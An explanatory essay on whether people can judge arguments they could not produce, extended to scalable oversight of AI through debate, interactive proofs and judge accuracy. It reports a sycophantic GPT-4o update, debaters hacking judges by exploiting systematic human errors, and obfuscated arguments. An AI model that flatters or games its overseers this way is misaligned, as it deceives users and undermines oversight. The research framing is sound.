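# Can people judge arguments they could not have produced? The evidence

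## What it means to judge an argument you could not have produced

People often have to accept or reject reasoning that they could not have worked out. Patients do this when a surgeon explains an operation, jurors when a chemist testifies, and students when a teacher writes a proof on the board. A growing number of people also do it when they check an AI system's work. The task can be very easy or close to impossible, depending on the argument.

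An arithmetic puzzle offers an easy case of judging an argument you could not have produced. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Asked what the ball costs, most people confidently give the wrong answer, 10 cents. In a book extract printed by TheJournal.ie (2012), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman says that more than half of students give this answer even at Harvard, MIT and Princeton. Practice helps little. In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, Raoelison and De Neys gave people 50 standard and control versions of the problem, and people mostly kept falling for the tempting answer throughout, even with time to think again.

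Yet the same people can follow the solution. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If x is the price of the ball, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2x = 0.10 and x is 5 cents. Someone who got the problem wrong can usually see at once that this is right. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) found that the right answer spread through large groups of students once they could discuss the problem.

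That person might serve on a jury where two toxicologists disagree about whether a chemical made the plaintiff ill. One says the dose was far below the level that harms rats. The other replies that the rat studies stopped too early to show the damage. Both have doctorates and sound certain. The juror understands every sentence but has no way to tell who is right.

In *Experts*, a philosophical paper on which specialists a layperson should trust, Goldman (2001) calls a statement esoteric if the layperson cannot find out whether it is true, and exoteric if the layperson may be able to check it. Some esoteric statements use words the listener has never learned. Others, like those of the toxicologists, are easy to understand, but a juror cannot check them. The listener is also poorly equipped to judge how strongly the evidence, if true, supports the conclusion. The bat-and-ball sum has no esoteric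 steps. It is a demonstrable problem, meaning that a person who did not find the right answer can be shown that it is right.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, describes two broad options for a juror, who can try to settle the scientific question or work out which witness is more reliable. It considers the first extremely unpromising because training gives the experts too large an advantage. Goldman sees some hope in watching the experts' exchange. If one expert has a rebuttal for every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the juror has a reason, though not a conclusive one, to think that the first knows more, even if the juror can't check any of the rebuttals. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies can also come from good coaching.

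Polish of that sort is a surface cue, a feature that can persuade people without bearing on whether the argument is sound. Confidence, jargon and fluency are others. Credentials are also surface cues, because an argument would be just as sound coming from a student as from a professor, although a professorship is some evidence of how often its holder is right. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed 54 mock jurors a videotaped trial in which two scientists testified on whether industrial chemicals called PCBs could have caused an illness. Stronger credentials made a witness more persuasive only when the testimony was highly complex. With simpler testimony, the jurors relied mainly on the content. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that people evaluate the argument when they can and fall back on evaluating the witness when they can't.

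Fixed terms make it easier to compare such different cases. Production means working out an answer or argument oneself, and evaluation means deciding whether someone else's is sound. The person who misses the puzzle and then accepts the sum has failed at production and succeeded at evaluation. A lay judge is someone, such as the juror, who must evaluate an argument in a field where they have no training. An exposed flaw is an error that someone has pointed out to the judge, rather than one the judge must find alone. The $1.20 total exposes the flaw in the 10-cent answer, and anyone can confirm it by adding. In court, the opposing expert points out the alleged flaw, and the juror must evaluate that accusation too, since the opposing expert may be the one who is wrong.

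### People who check AI systems

Supervisors of AI systems are increasingly in the juror's position, because they rate answers, approve actions and correct drafts in subjects where they have less knowledge than the system. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe the resulting problem. People would most like AI to help where human judgement is unreliable, but they need human judgement to know whether the help is any good. Researchers in scalable oversight are trying to solve this problem with methods meant to let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

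The ratings also matter because they are used to train the systems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company gives a model a prompt, scores its responses with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. If raters prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a clumsy right one, training will make persuasive wrong answers more common. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and the company began withdrawing it three days after the release. OpenAI thinks the clicks probably contributed, along with other changes, by weakening the main reward signal, which had held the flattery in check. The episode shows how strongly ratings can steer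 a model, but it is much weaker evidence about people's ability to evaluate arguments, because users were clicking on what they liked and had not been asked to judge soundness.

Approval raises a similar difficulty. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one request had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of them caught it. Anthropic published these figures to explain why an automated check was replacing the requests, so it had an interest in showing that the requests worked poorly. The testers were professionals and the danger was meant to be obvious, so their failure looks like inattention rather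 than an inability to follow the reasoning, though an overseer can have both problems.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, criticizes developers for often offering a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without specifying what the person verifies, what information they see, or how anyone tracks their accuracy, which is hard to do.

### What a fair test needs

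An experimenter needs a right answer that does not depend on the judges' opinions. The bat-and-ball problem has one, but a live dispute in toxicology usually does not, so researchers often plant an error in a sound argument. Ideally, the experimenter knows whether the reasoning is correct as well as whether the conclusion is true, because a flawed proof can end in a true theorem, and a judge would be right to reject that proof.

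A study also needs evidence that the judge could not have produced the argument. The simplest check is to ask for an answer before showing the argument. Recchia and colleagues did this with two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Their participants' initial answers were right 55% of the time, slightly better than chance.

Without such a check, it is easy to mistake knowledge for evaluation. A person might know the answers to 20 questions out of 100 and accept an adviser's answers to the other 80. If the adviser is right on 75% of those, the person scores 20 + 60 = 80. That is higher than the score of an adviser who is right 75% of the time overall, and higher than the person would score alone (about 60, with guessing), but the person has not evaluated any arguments. Recchia and colleagues suspect that this strategy accounts for part of an earlier, more hopeful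 result from Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked with a language model outscored both the model and people without help.

The test must include sound arguments as well as flawed ones. Imagine 100 arguments, of which 50 are flawed. Judges A and B each reject 40 of the flawed ones, but A also rejects 10 of the sound ones and B rejects 40. Both catch 80% of the flaws, so they would score the same in a study that used only flawed arguments. Across all 100 arguments, however, A is right 80 times (40 flawed arguments rejected and 40 sound ones accepted) and B is right 50 times (40 and 10), which is the score expected from random guessing.

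Judge A, who accepts 80% of sound arguments and 20% of flawed ones, shows discrimination, which means rejecting flawed arguments more often than sound ones. Judge B, who accepts 20% of each, shows general scepticism, which means rejecting more arguments of both kinds. One way to measure the difference is to plot the share of sound arguments a judge accepts against the share of flawed ones, join that point to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) of the graph, and measure the area under the line. An area of 0.5 is chance performance and 1 is perfect. For a judge who only says yes or no, the area is (1 + h − f) / 2, where h is the share of sound arguments accepted and f is the share of flawed ones accepted. A scores (1 + 0.8 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.8, and B scores (1 + 0.2 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.5.

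Researchers have been misled by confusing general suspicion with the ability to tell true from false. Bad News is an online game, played by over a million people, in which players spread misinformation to learn its tricks. Early evaluations found that players trusted false headlines less afterwards, and this finding built the game's reputation. But Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) report in *Re-examining the bad news game* that when two of them reanalysed the data with the area measure, in all but two cases players had become more suspicious of headlines in general but no better at telling true from false. One of the two exceptions was a large Indian study that used one set of headlines before the game and another after it for every participant, so the later headlines may have been easier to judge. Seabrooke and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 150 Indian participants,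 varied which set came first, and found no improvement in telling true from false.

Headlines are not arguments, but the same measurement problem applies to both, and to graded ratings too. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, give an example in which accuracy is rated from 0 to 1, and false news averages 0.36 and true news 0.60. The difference of 0.24 is the discrimination, which they call discernment. False news is rated 0.36 above the ideal of 0 and true news 0.40 below the ideal of 1, so the ratings lean towards scepticism by 0.04. Across 67 articles and 194,438 participants, they found good discrimination and a small lean towards scepticism. Seabrooke and colleagues object that differences between average ratings still mix discrimination with the lean. Pfänder and Altay reply that their main findings survive a stricter analysis of the studies for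 which they had the individual ratings.

### Comparing the judge with simple deference

The deference baseline is the accuracy a judge would get by accepting every answer from an adviser without reading the arguments. When the adviser is usually right, this is the most important comparison for a judge's accuracy. If the adviser is right 75% of the time, a judge who accepts everything is also right 75% of the time, without distinguishing sound arguments from flawed ones. A report of "75% accuracy with AI help" therefore does not by itself show that anyone evaluated the arguments. In one experiment by Recchia and colleagues, with an adviser that was right 75% of the time, two groups of people who read its arguments and then researched the questions online reached 73% and 74% accuracy.

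The baseline changes with the quality of the adviser. The table shows how often judges A and B would each be right if they applied their habits to 100 arguments from advisers of different quality.

| | Adviser right 50% of the time | Adviser right 75% of the time | Adviser right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A (rejects 80% of flawed, 20% of sound) | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Judge B (rejects 80% of flawed, 80% of sound) | 50 | 35 | 26 |
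| Accepting everything unread | 50 | 75 | 90 |

Judge A has real skill but still does worse than blind acceptance once the adviser is right more than 80% of the time. Evaluating beats deferring only if the judge rejects more flawed arguments than sound ones. With the 90% adviser, A rejects 8 flawed arguments and 18 sound ones. The table probably overstates A's performance, since it assumes that A catches the same share of flaws however good the adviser is, and a better adviser's remaining mistakes may well be harder to spot.

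A judge can match the baseline accuracy without being able to tell flawed items from sound ones, or fall below it despite telling them apart fairly well, so a study should report both accuracy and discrimination. Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. If the 8 flawed items were commands that would have wiped a database, most people would accept 18 needless refusals to stop them.

Experimenters set the baseline, which is the score a judge would get by always deferring to the adviser, sometimes without drawing attention to it. In consultancy, a common comparison procedure in AI research, one adviser argues to the judge for an answer that the experimenter has assigned, right or wrong. When half of the assigned answers are wrong, a judge who always defers scores only 50%, so any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones shows clearly in the score. In open consultancy, the adviser argues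 for the answer it prefers, so a good adviser is usually right and the baseline is hard to beat. Open consultancy is closer to how people use AI systems outside the laboratory.

Puzzle experiments, classroom studies, peer review trials with planted errors, mock trials and experiments with AI advisers can all measure how well people tell sound arguments from unsound ones, provided the researcher knows which are unsound and shows judges both kinds. These studies mostly use short tasks with little at stake. Records of real verdicts, conference reviews and AI-written proofs come from decisions that mattered, but they often lack an independent answer key. Without one, researchers can measure how much judges agree with one another but not how often they are right.

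## Theoretical reasons why judging should be easier than producing, and why it might not be

Computer science offers the clearest case for thinking that judging is easier than producing. One example is the problem of finding numbers among 12, 19, 27, 31, 44, 58, 63 and 75 that add up to exactly 150. Someone who tries every selection may have to go through 256 of them, but confirming the answer "12, 63 and 75" takes only two additions. With 100 numbers, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ selections to search, while checking an answer takes at most 99 additions. Cleverer search methods greatly reduce the work, but it still grows exponentially if the numbers are long.

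Computer scientists count a problem as easy if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size (n² or n³, say, as opposed to 2ⁿ). P is the class of yes-or-no problems that are easy in this sense. NP is the class in which every "yes" has evidence, like the list 12, 63, 75, that is easy to check. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Researchers in scalable oversight often start from this belief. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras cite complexity theory for the principle that "it is easier to verify a solution than to find one".

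This is weaker support than it looks, because NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. P ≠ NP would therefore mean only that checking is easier than finding for some problems selected for being checkable. Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one line that prints "hello", but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. Even in the number puzzle, three numbers prove that the answer is yes, but when the answer is no, there is generally no known evidence that is as short and as easy to check. Many important claims are negative in this way, such as the claim that a program has no security hole.

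A defender of the principle can answer that the program example compares the easiest case of production with the hardest case of evaluation. A manager who receives a program she cannot follow can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. She needs to be able to check enough good programs to get her work done, not every possible program. A reviewer can also often confirm a security hole he would never have found himself, for instance by watching an attacker use it.

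Sending back unclear work helps less if the producer wants to deceive, because a dishonest programmer will look for a program that clearly seems to stop but doesn't. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one partly because nobody expects the reviewer to catch everything. Confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out can also be hard, as it is for a juror who hears one toxicologist criticize another. It is hard to know how common such cases are, because people seldom record a flaw they can't recognize even when they see it. Software is a good place to look for them, because running the attack shows who was right.

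### Narrowing a dispute to one step

An interactive proof extends checking beyond written solutions. A powerful prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier asks it questions, often random ones so that a lying prover cannot prepare. Suppose the prover claims to have multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers. Redoing the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about a billion steps. In Freivalds' check, which takes about three million, the verifier multiplies a random list of zeros and ones by the two original tables in turn and, separately, by the claimed product, then checks whether the results match. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, so its chance of passing ten independent tests is at most 1 in 1,024.

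*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Each system answers a question, and then they take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. The proposal is for tasks where a person could not spot a flaw in an answer but might recognize it if the other debater pointed it out. That criticism may itself be flawed, so the first debater gets to reply, and so on.

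"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument, so the judge never sees a full list of the merits of both places. But if both debaters are strong, one of them running out of replies is evidence about all the lines they did not follow. Similarly, a novice who could not evaluate a single move in Go can count the score at the end and learn which player was probably better.

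Alice wins a two-statement debate if there is some statement x such that, for every reply y Bob could make, the judge sides with her. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues show that if the number of rounds may grow as a fixed power of the question's size, perfect players can lead an easy-to-run judging procedure to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, and is thought to be far larger than NP.

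Counting prime numbers shows how the narrowing works. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice says there are seven.

1. Bob asks her to split the count. Her two halves must add up to seven, so she says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob says the second half is wrong.
2. She splits that half into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the second number.
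3. She says one of 12 and 13 is prime, and one of 14 and 15. Bob disputes the claim about 14 and 15.
4. She says that 15 is the prime. The judge works out that 15 = 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

The judge checked three sums and one number, and never counted the primes. If a total is wrong, at least one of its halves must be wrong, so Alice's false total forces her to make a false claim about a smaller range at every stage. If her total had been right and she had answered truthfully throughout, Bob would have had no false half to choose and would have lost at the end. Each extra round doubles the range they can cover, so 30 rounds are enough for the numbers below about a billion. The same method works for a long calculation. Alice states the result at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains the error, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about one step out of a million.

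The judge may not have to read everything the debaters wrote. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit of s simple logical operations can compute the answer, debaters can arrange their argument so that the judge needs to inspect at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of it. For a million operations, that is about 23 bits, roughly the size of three letters of ordinary computer text.

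These results depend on several assumptions, and Irving and colleagues describe their complexity arguments only as analogies. Their central assumption is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and experiments are needed to show whether that holds in a given setting. The judge must also get the last step right, and the dispute must break down into steps with definite answers. A dispute about prime numbers does, but it is much less clear that a dispute about whether a medical trial was well designed does. Finally, the debaters must not be able to falsify the evidence they show. Irving and colleagues met this condition in a small test by letting two debaters select pixels from an image of a handwritten digit but not change them. A weak image classifier had to name the digit after seeing only six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% when the pixels were random to 88.9% when the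 debaters chose them.

The debaters' abilities matter as well. The original argument assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power, so it left open the possibility that telling the truth takes far more work than anyone could do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras reduced this worry for tasks that a program could complete in T steps, by designing debates in which the honest side needs only about T log T steps and a fixed number of human judgements, yet has the advantage even over a dishonest side with unlimited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that debate still requires two equally able systems, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. It offers proofs that need only one prover, but these work only for special kinds of calculation, such as those whose result stays the same even if a small share of the answers from the people or databases consulted are wrong.

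### Tangled arguments and predictable judges

Bob's job in the prime example is easy only if he can tell which half is wrong. If he can't count the primes himself, he may be sure that the total is too high but still have to guess which half contains the error. A dishonest debater can exploit this by building an argument from many plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note that the debater need not know where the error is either. If there are 1,000 steps and Bob has no idea which one fails, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the right one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Because of it, the British government's AI Security Institute expects, in its research agenda *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, that debate and similar methods will not by themselves produce approximately honest systems.

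Distrusting every argument with many uncertain steps does not solve the judge's problem, because some of those arguments are sound. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps. If each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If each has a 99.9% chance, it is 90%. The verdict therefore depends on telling a 99% step from a 99.9% step, which few people could do.

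*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution. One AI breaks the claim into parts and another estimates how likely each part is to be true. The method accepts only stable arguments, meaning roughly that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. It rejects all unstable arguments, including sound ones, because it can't distinguish the sound ones from the unsound. That is a reasonable tradeoff if enough important truths have stable arguments, but nobody knows how many do. The subject is also hard for experts. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors later found and fixed.

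Debate can also fail at the last step, when the judge decides. A majority vote can correct random mistakes. If each of 11 judges independently has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right 92% of the time. But if a misleading question gives each judge a 70% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong 92% of the time, and adding more such judges makes the result worse. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Voudouris, Witte and Akata showed in 2026 how such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Voudouris and colleagues call exploiting these errors judge hacking, and suggest juries of varied judges as a possible remedy. Such juries should help to the extent that their members make different systematic errors.

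A low average error rate gives little protection. If people answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly, they still get 10,000 wrong out of a million, and training rewards a debater for steering the argument towards those 10,000. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) suggests letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule the judge on a small fraction of questions. A claim then wins only if its argument would survive any set of human errors of that size. A commenter, Wei Dai, asked how anyone could measure the fraction when many of the questions have no known right answer. Irving answered that larger teams of experts could sometimes supply better answers. Failing that, developers could raise the fraction until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little, an option he called not amazing. This would set the fraction by what keeps the system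 useful, which may be lower than safety requires.

Some evidence suggests the worry is practical. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that presentation tricks such as jargon and verbosity, taken together, shifted people's verdicts even though the evidence in the story stayed the same. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used AI judges, calls hacking the judge the default outcome of current debate training unless developers restrict the debaters. The danger is probably greatest in tasks without clear standards. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that AI safety research includes many such tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

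### How far repeated checks can help a fallible person

Formal analyses of debate usually treat the human's answers as correct by definition. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, instead assume that the person makes mistakes, and calculate what a series of checks can still achieve. In their setting, one AI makes a claim, and one person asks for details and checks them. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out first.

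In each round, the guarantee against false claims depends on q, the highest chance that a false claim passes a check the person carries out correctly, and c, the lowest chance that the person carries it out correctly. A false claim is sure to be caught only if the person does the check correctly and the check exposes it, so it passes one round with a probability of at most 1 − c(1 − q). The guarantee for true claims depends on c and on a, the lowest chance that the AI supplies an adequate answer. If these numbers stay the same in every round, a false claim passes all n rounds with a probability of at most [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ, and a true one with a probability of at least (ac)ⁿ.

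The running example is a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. The organizer lists everything the schedule must satisfy, draws one requirement at random, and compares it with the original records. If there are 10 requirements and the schedule breaks one, a correct check has a one in ten chance of exposing the problem, so the chance of missing it is q = 0.9. Freivalds' check is stronger, with q = 0.5. The table assumes that the person does each check correctly 98% of the time and that the AI always supplies what is needed.

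| Checks, all of which must pass | False claim accepted, at most (q = 0.5) | False claim accepted, at most (q = 0.9) | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 60% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 36% | 82% |
| 30 | almost 0% | 4.5% | 55% |

Five strong checks reduce the risk of accepting a false claim to below 5%, and a true claim still has at least a 90% chance of being accepted. Weak checks need 30 rounds to reduce the risk that far, and the minimum chance of accepting a true claim then falls to 55%, because each round is another chance for the person to make a mistake. With 100 requirements instead of 10, the organizer would need about 300 random checks, so checking the whole list would be better.

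Repetition also does not correct a mistake that the person makes every time. If the organizer misunderstands what counts as a conflict, c is 0 for that kind of conflict, so the bound is 1 for one round and still 1ⁿ = 1 after n rounds. More generally, if there is a 10% chance that a reviewer has a blind spot covering the whole problem, no number of checks by that reviewer can guarantee a risk below 10%. The mathematics of Zhang and colleagues does not require the rounds to be independent, but the figure for c must hold after every possible exchange, including one in which the AI is trying to confuse the reviewer, and this is hard to establish for a person.

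Splitting a task into small checks makes each one easier but leaves less effort for each. Zhang and colleagues compare multiplying two tables of numbers directly with doing five Freivalds checks for the same total effort. They assume that a person gets the direct multiplication right 93.8% of the time, and so could accept a false answer up to 6.2% of the time. With the five small checks, the person would accept a false answer at most 3.3% of the time and a true answer at least 91% of the time. But if the direct multiplication were half as mentally demanding as they assumed, its risk of accepting a false answer would be 3.4%, and the advantage of small checks would largely disappear. These figures come from a model of effort, not from observing people, so they only show the conditions under which small checks would help.

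### Theories about the people who judge

Psychologists have asked a similar question about groups working on problems together. Patrick Laughlin, a social psychologist, wanted to explain why one member with the right answer is sometimes enough for the whole group to adopt it, a pattern known as truth wins. In work with Alan Ellis published in 1986, he gave four conditions that make a problem demonstrable:

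- The group agrees on a system of ideas for settling the question, such as arithmetic.
- There is enough information to reach an answer within that system.
- Members who have the wrong answer know the system well enough to recognize the right one when they see it.
- The member who has the right answer has the ability, the motivation and the time to demonstrate it.

The bat-and-ball puzzle meets all four of Laughlin's conditions among adults who can add. The toxicology dispute fails the third condition for a juror, and may fail the second for everyone if the right rat studies don't exist. An honest debater facing a tangled argument fails the fourth, because the debater can know that a conclusion is wrong without being able to show it. The conditions don't establish how often ordinary people meet the third one, and psychologists have offered opposite answers.

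The optimistic answer comes from *Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011), which proposes that human reasoning evolved for exchanging arguments, and not mainly for improving one's own beliefs. A speaker who wants to persuade has little use for arguments against his own view. He also has little reason to perfect an argument in advance, because listeners might raise many different objections and it takes less effort to answer only the ones they do raise. A listener, however, loses if she is swayed by a bad argument or if she rejects a good one that could have told her something useful.

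In the 2016 review *The Argumentative Theory*, Mercier concludes that people are biased and lazy when they produce arguments but demanding and objective when they evaluate other people's. On this view, people who say 10 cents in the bat-and-ball puzzle have made up weak support for their first guess, and would judge the same reasoning more carefully if it came from someone else. Mercier also describes signs that the skill appears early. In one experiment, three-year-olds tended to believe a character who said a dog went one way "because I've seen him go in this direction" over one who merely repeated that the dog had gone that way.

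Mercier notes that a listener may evaluate an argument correctly and still reject its conclusion, because she had strong reasons to believe the opposite or distrusts the speaker. This makes the theory harder to test, since a listener who doesn't change her mind may still have evaluated the argument well. An evolved talent for weighing reasons would also be of limited use to lay judges. It would help a juror notice that an expert's argument is circular, but it would not tell her how long a study of rats must last.

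Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued in a 1999 paper, *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, that in many fields the skill needed to do something well is the same skill needed to recognize when someone has done it well. In their example, a person who doesn't know the rules of grammar will write ungrammatical sentences and, for the same reason, fail to notice what is wrong with them. Kruger and Dunning were mainly explaining why poor performers overrate themselves, but they meant the claim to cover judgements of other people too.

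The two theories conflict less than they seem to. Someone who gets the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong usually knows how to add but didn't check the answer, so laziness explains the error well. Careful reading won't help someone who lacks the knowledge to read a chemical formula. The theories conflict over the many cases in between, where people know some of what they need and might learn the rest from an argument. A listener who could not have recalled a rule of grammar may understand it when someone states it and shows how it applies, but a fluent speaker can also convince her of a rule that doesn't exist.

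### The novice who cannot follow the experts

For cases where an explanation no longer helps, Goldman lists five sources of evidence about which expert to trust:

- how the two argue with and answer each other
- whether other experts agree with them
- what people who assess experts think of them, including the assessments behind degrees and professional posts
- whether they have interests or biases that might distort their views
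- how often they have been right before

All but the first allow the layperson to ignore the argument altogether and evaluate the person making it.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they didn't form their views independently. Suppose a toxicologist is four times as likely to call a chemical harmful when it is as when it isn't. If a juror starts with even odds that the chemical is harmful, her testimony that it is raises them to 4 to 1. A second, equally reliable expert who reached the same view independently raises them to 16 to 1. But if he would have repeated whatever she said, the odds stay at 4 to 1, however sincerely he agrees. Goldman made this point about followers who accept a leader's views without question. It also applies to copies of one AI model, which are likely to make the same mistakes.

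Goldman considers track records most promising, because statements that a layperson can't check today may become checkable later. Few people can calculate when an eclipse will happen, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. After enough correct predictions, a layperson has good reason to trust the astronomer's next one without understanding the astronomy. The method works less well for questions that are never settled in public. A good record on checkable questions is also weaker evidence about uncheckable ones if the expert, or the AI system, can tell which questions are checkable.

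### Where the theories predict different results

These theories make different predictions about a person who has failed to solve a problem and then reads a sound solution and a flawed one. If Mercier and Sperber are right, that person should often prefer the sound one, even when it contradicts their first answer. If Kruger and Dunning are right, the people who were worst at solving the problem should also be worst at telling the two solutions apart. Laughlin's conditions imply that the kind of problem matters most, so the same people should judge well in arithmetic and poorly in toxicology.

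Another test would be to show people their own earlier argument as if a stranger had written it. If they missed its faults the first time because they were lazy, they should now find them, but if they lacked the skill, they should miss them again, since they learn nothing from the change of name.

Judges' responses to criticism can show whether the hopeful or the unhopeful account of debate is right. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, pointing out a real error should lower a judge's confidence much more than falsely accusing a sound argument does. If the two have about the same effect, criticism is making judges more sceptical in general without helping them tell sound arguments from flawed ones. The difference should also shrink as arguments get longer and the critic has more trouble finding the faulty step. Adding judges should help when their mistakes are scattered, but hurt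 on questions that mislead most of them in the same direction.

Goldman's account predicts that beyond some level of difficulty, lay judges will do better if they ignore the arguments and look at track records and independent agreement. An experiment could test this by giving one group only the arguments and another only the advisers' past results, and finding the level of difficulty at which the second group starts to do better than the first.

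## Experiments with logic and arithmetic puzzles

Psychologists often study evaluation with short puzzles that have one right answer, which most people miss. The best known is the selection task, which Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the four cards obey the rule.

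Most people pick the E, or the E and the 4. The right answer is the E and the 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Turning over the 4 is useless, because the card obeys the rule whatever letter is on the back. The K doesn't matter, because the rule is only about vowels.

In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil reported that 70% to 80% of students solved the task when they discussed it in small groups, compared with 10% to 20% of those working alone. Massolo and Traversi, in *Razonamiento colaborativo en una tarea de evaluación de argumentos* (2023), cite two experiments by other researchers in which the success rate rose less, from 9% to 50% in one and from 20% to 62% in the other.

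Some groups probably worked out the answer together, so they were producing an argument rather than only judging one that a member had already found. If 15% of people can solve the task alone, a group of five has only a 56% chance of including a solver (1 − 0.85⁵). Massolo and Traversi note that in three studies of the task, including Moshman and Geil's, some groups got the right answer although no member had given it beforehand.

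Even when a group included someone who had solved the puzzle, that person may have persuaded the others by sounding confident. If people with the right answer are usually more confident, and everyone else follows the most confident member, the group will usually adopt the right answer without anyone evaluating an argument. It would follow a confident member who was wrong just as readily. To test whether people are judging the argument or following confidence, an experimenter can present the argument without the speaker, or look for groups in which the person with the right answer is not the most confident.

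### Printed arguments from strangers

In the first experiment of *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave 42 students in Paris the bat-and-ball puzzle and two similar ones. After answering each puzzle, the student read a printed argument from an earlier participant, either for the right answer or for the tempting wrong one. The arguments were about equally long, and none contained phrases like "it's obvious" or "I guess".

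Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one switched in 18 of 40 cases (45%). None switched in the 35 cases where a student had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one. Confidence can't explain the difference, because the written arguments showed no sign of it. But the students who never switched could already solve the puzzle, so their results show that a flawed argument rarely changes the mind of someone who knows the answer. They provide little evidence about people who don't know it.

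In a larger online experiment, Trouche and colleagues gave 215 people a different puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people answer that it can't be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The right answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

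Of the 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) switched after reading one argument for the right answer, and 62 of those could then explain why it was right. The 19 people who had understood the puzzle from the start all kept their answer. People who were more confident in the wrong answer were no less likely to switch, with 42% of the more confident half switching compared with 36% of the less confident half. This is surprising because 35% of the people with the wrong answer had chosen the top of the confidence scale, "as confident as in the things I'm most confident about". Perhaps the argument was so short that people saw the point before they could think of objections.

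A follow-up comes closer to measuring whether people can tell sound arguments from unsound ones. Trouche and colleagues changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person, which makes "cannot be determined" the right answer and the old argument for "yes" unsound. Both this group and a group working on the original puzzle saw arguments for both answers. With the original question, 21 of the 50 people who had started with the wrong answer (42%) accepted the argument for "yes". With the altered question, 1 of 26 (4%) did. These rates give a score of (1 + 0.42 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.69 on the scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

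So people were not just reacting to the wording. But the test was easy, because the unsound argument answered a different question from the one asked, and the 26 people had already chosen the right answer.

The experimenters might also have picked unusually clear arguments without meaning to. To check, they randomly selected five sound arguments that participants had written. These persuaded 49% of their readers, from 33% for the weakest to 63% for the strongest. The experimenters' own choice was one of the less effective arguments.

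### When the confident member is wrong

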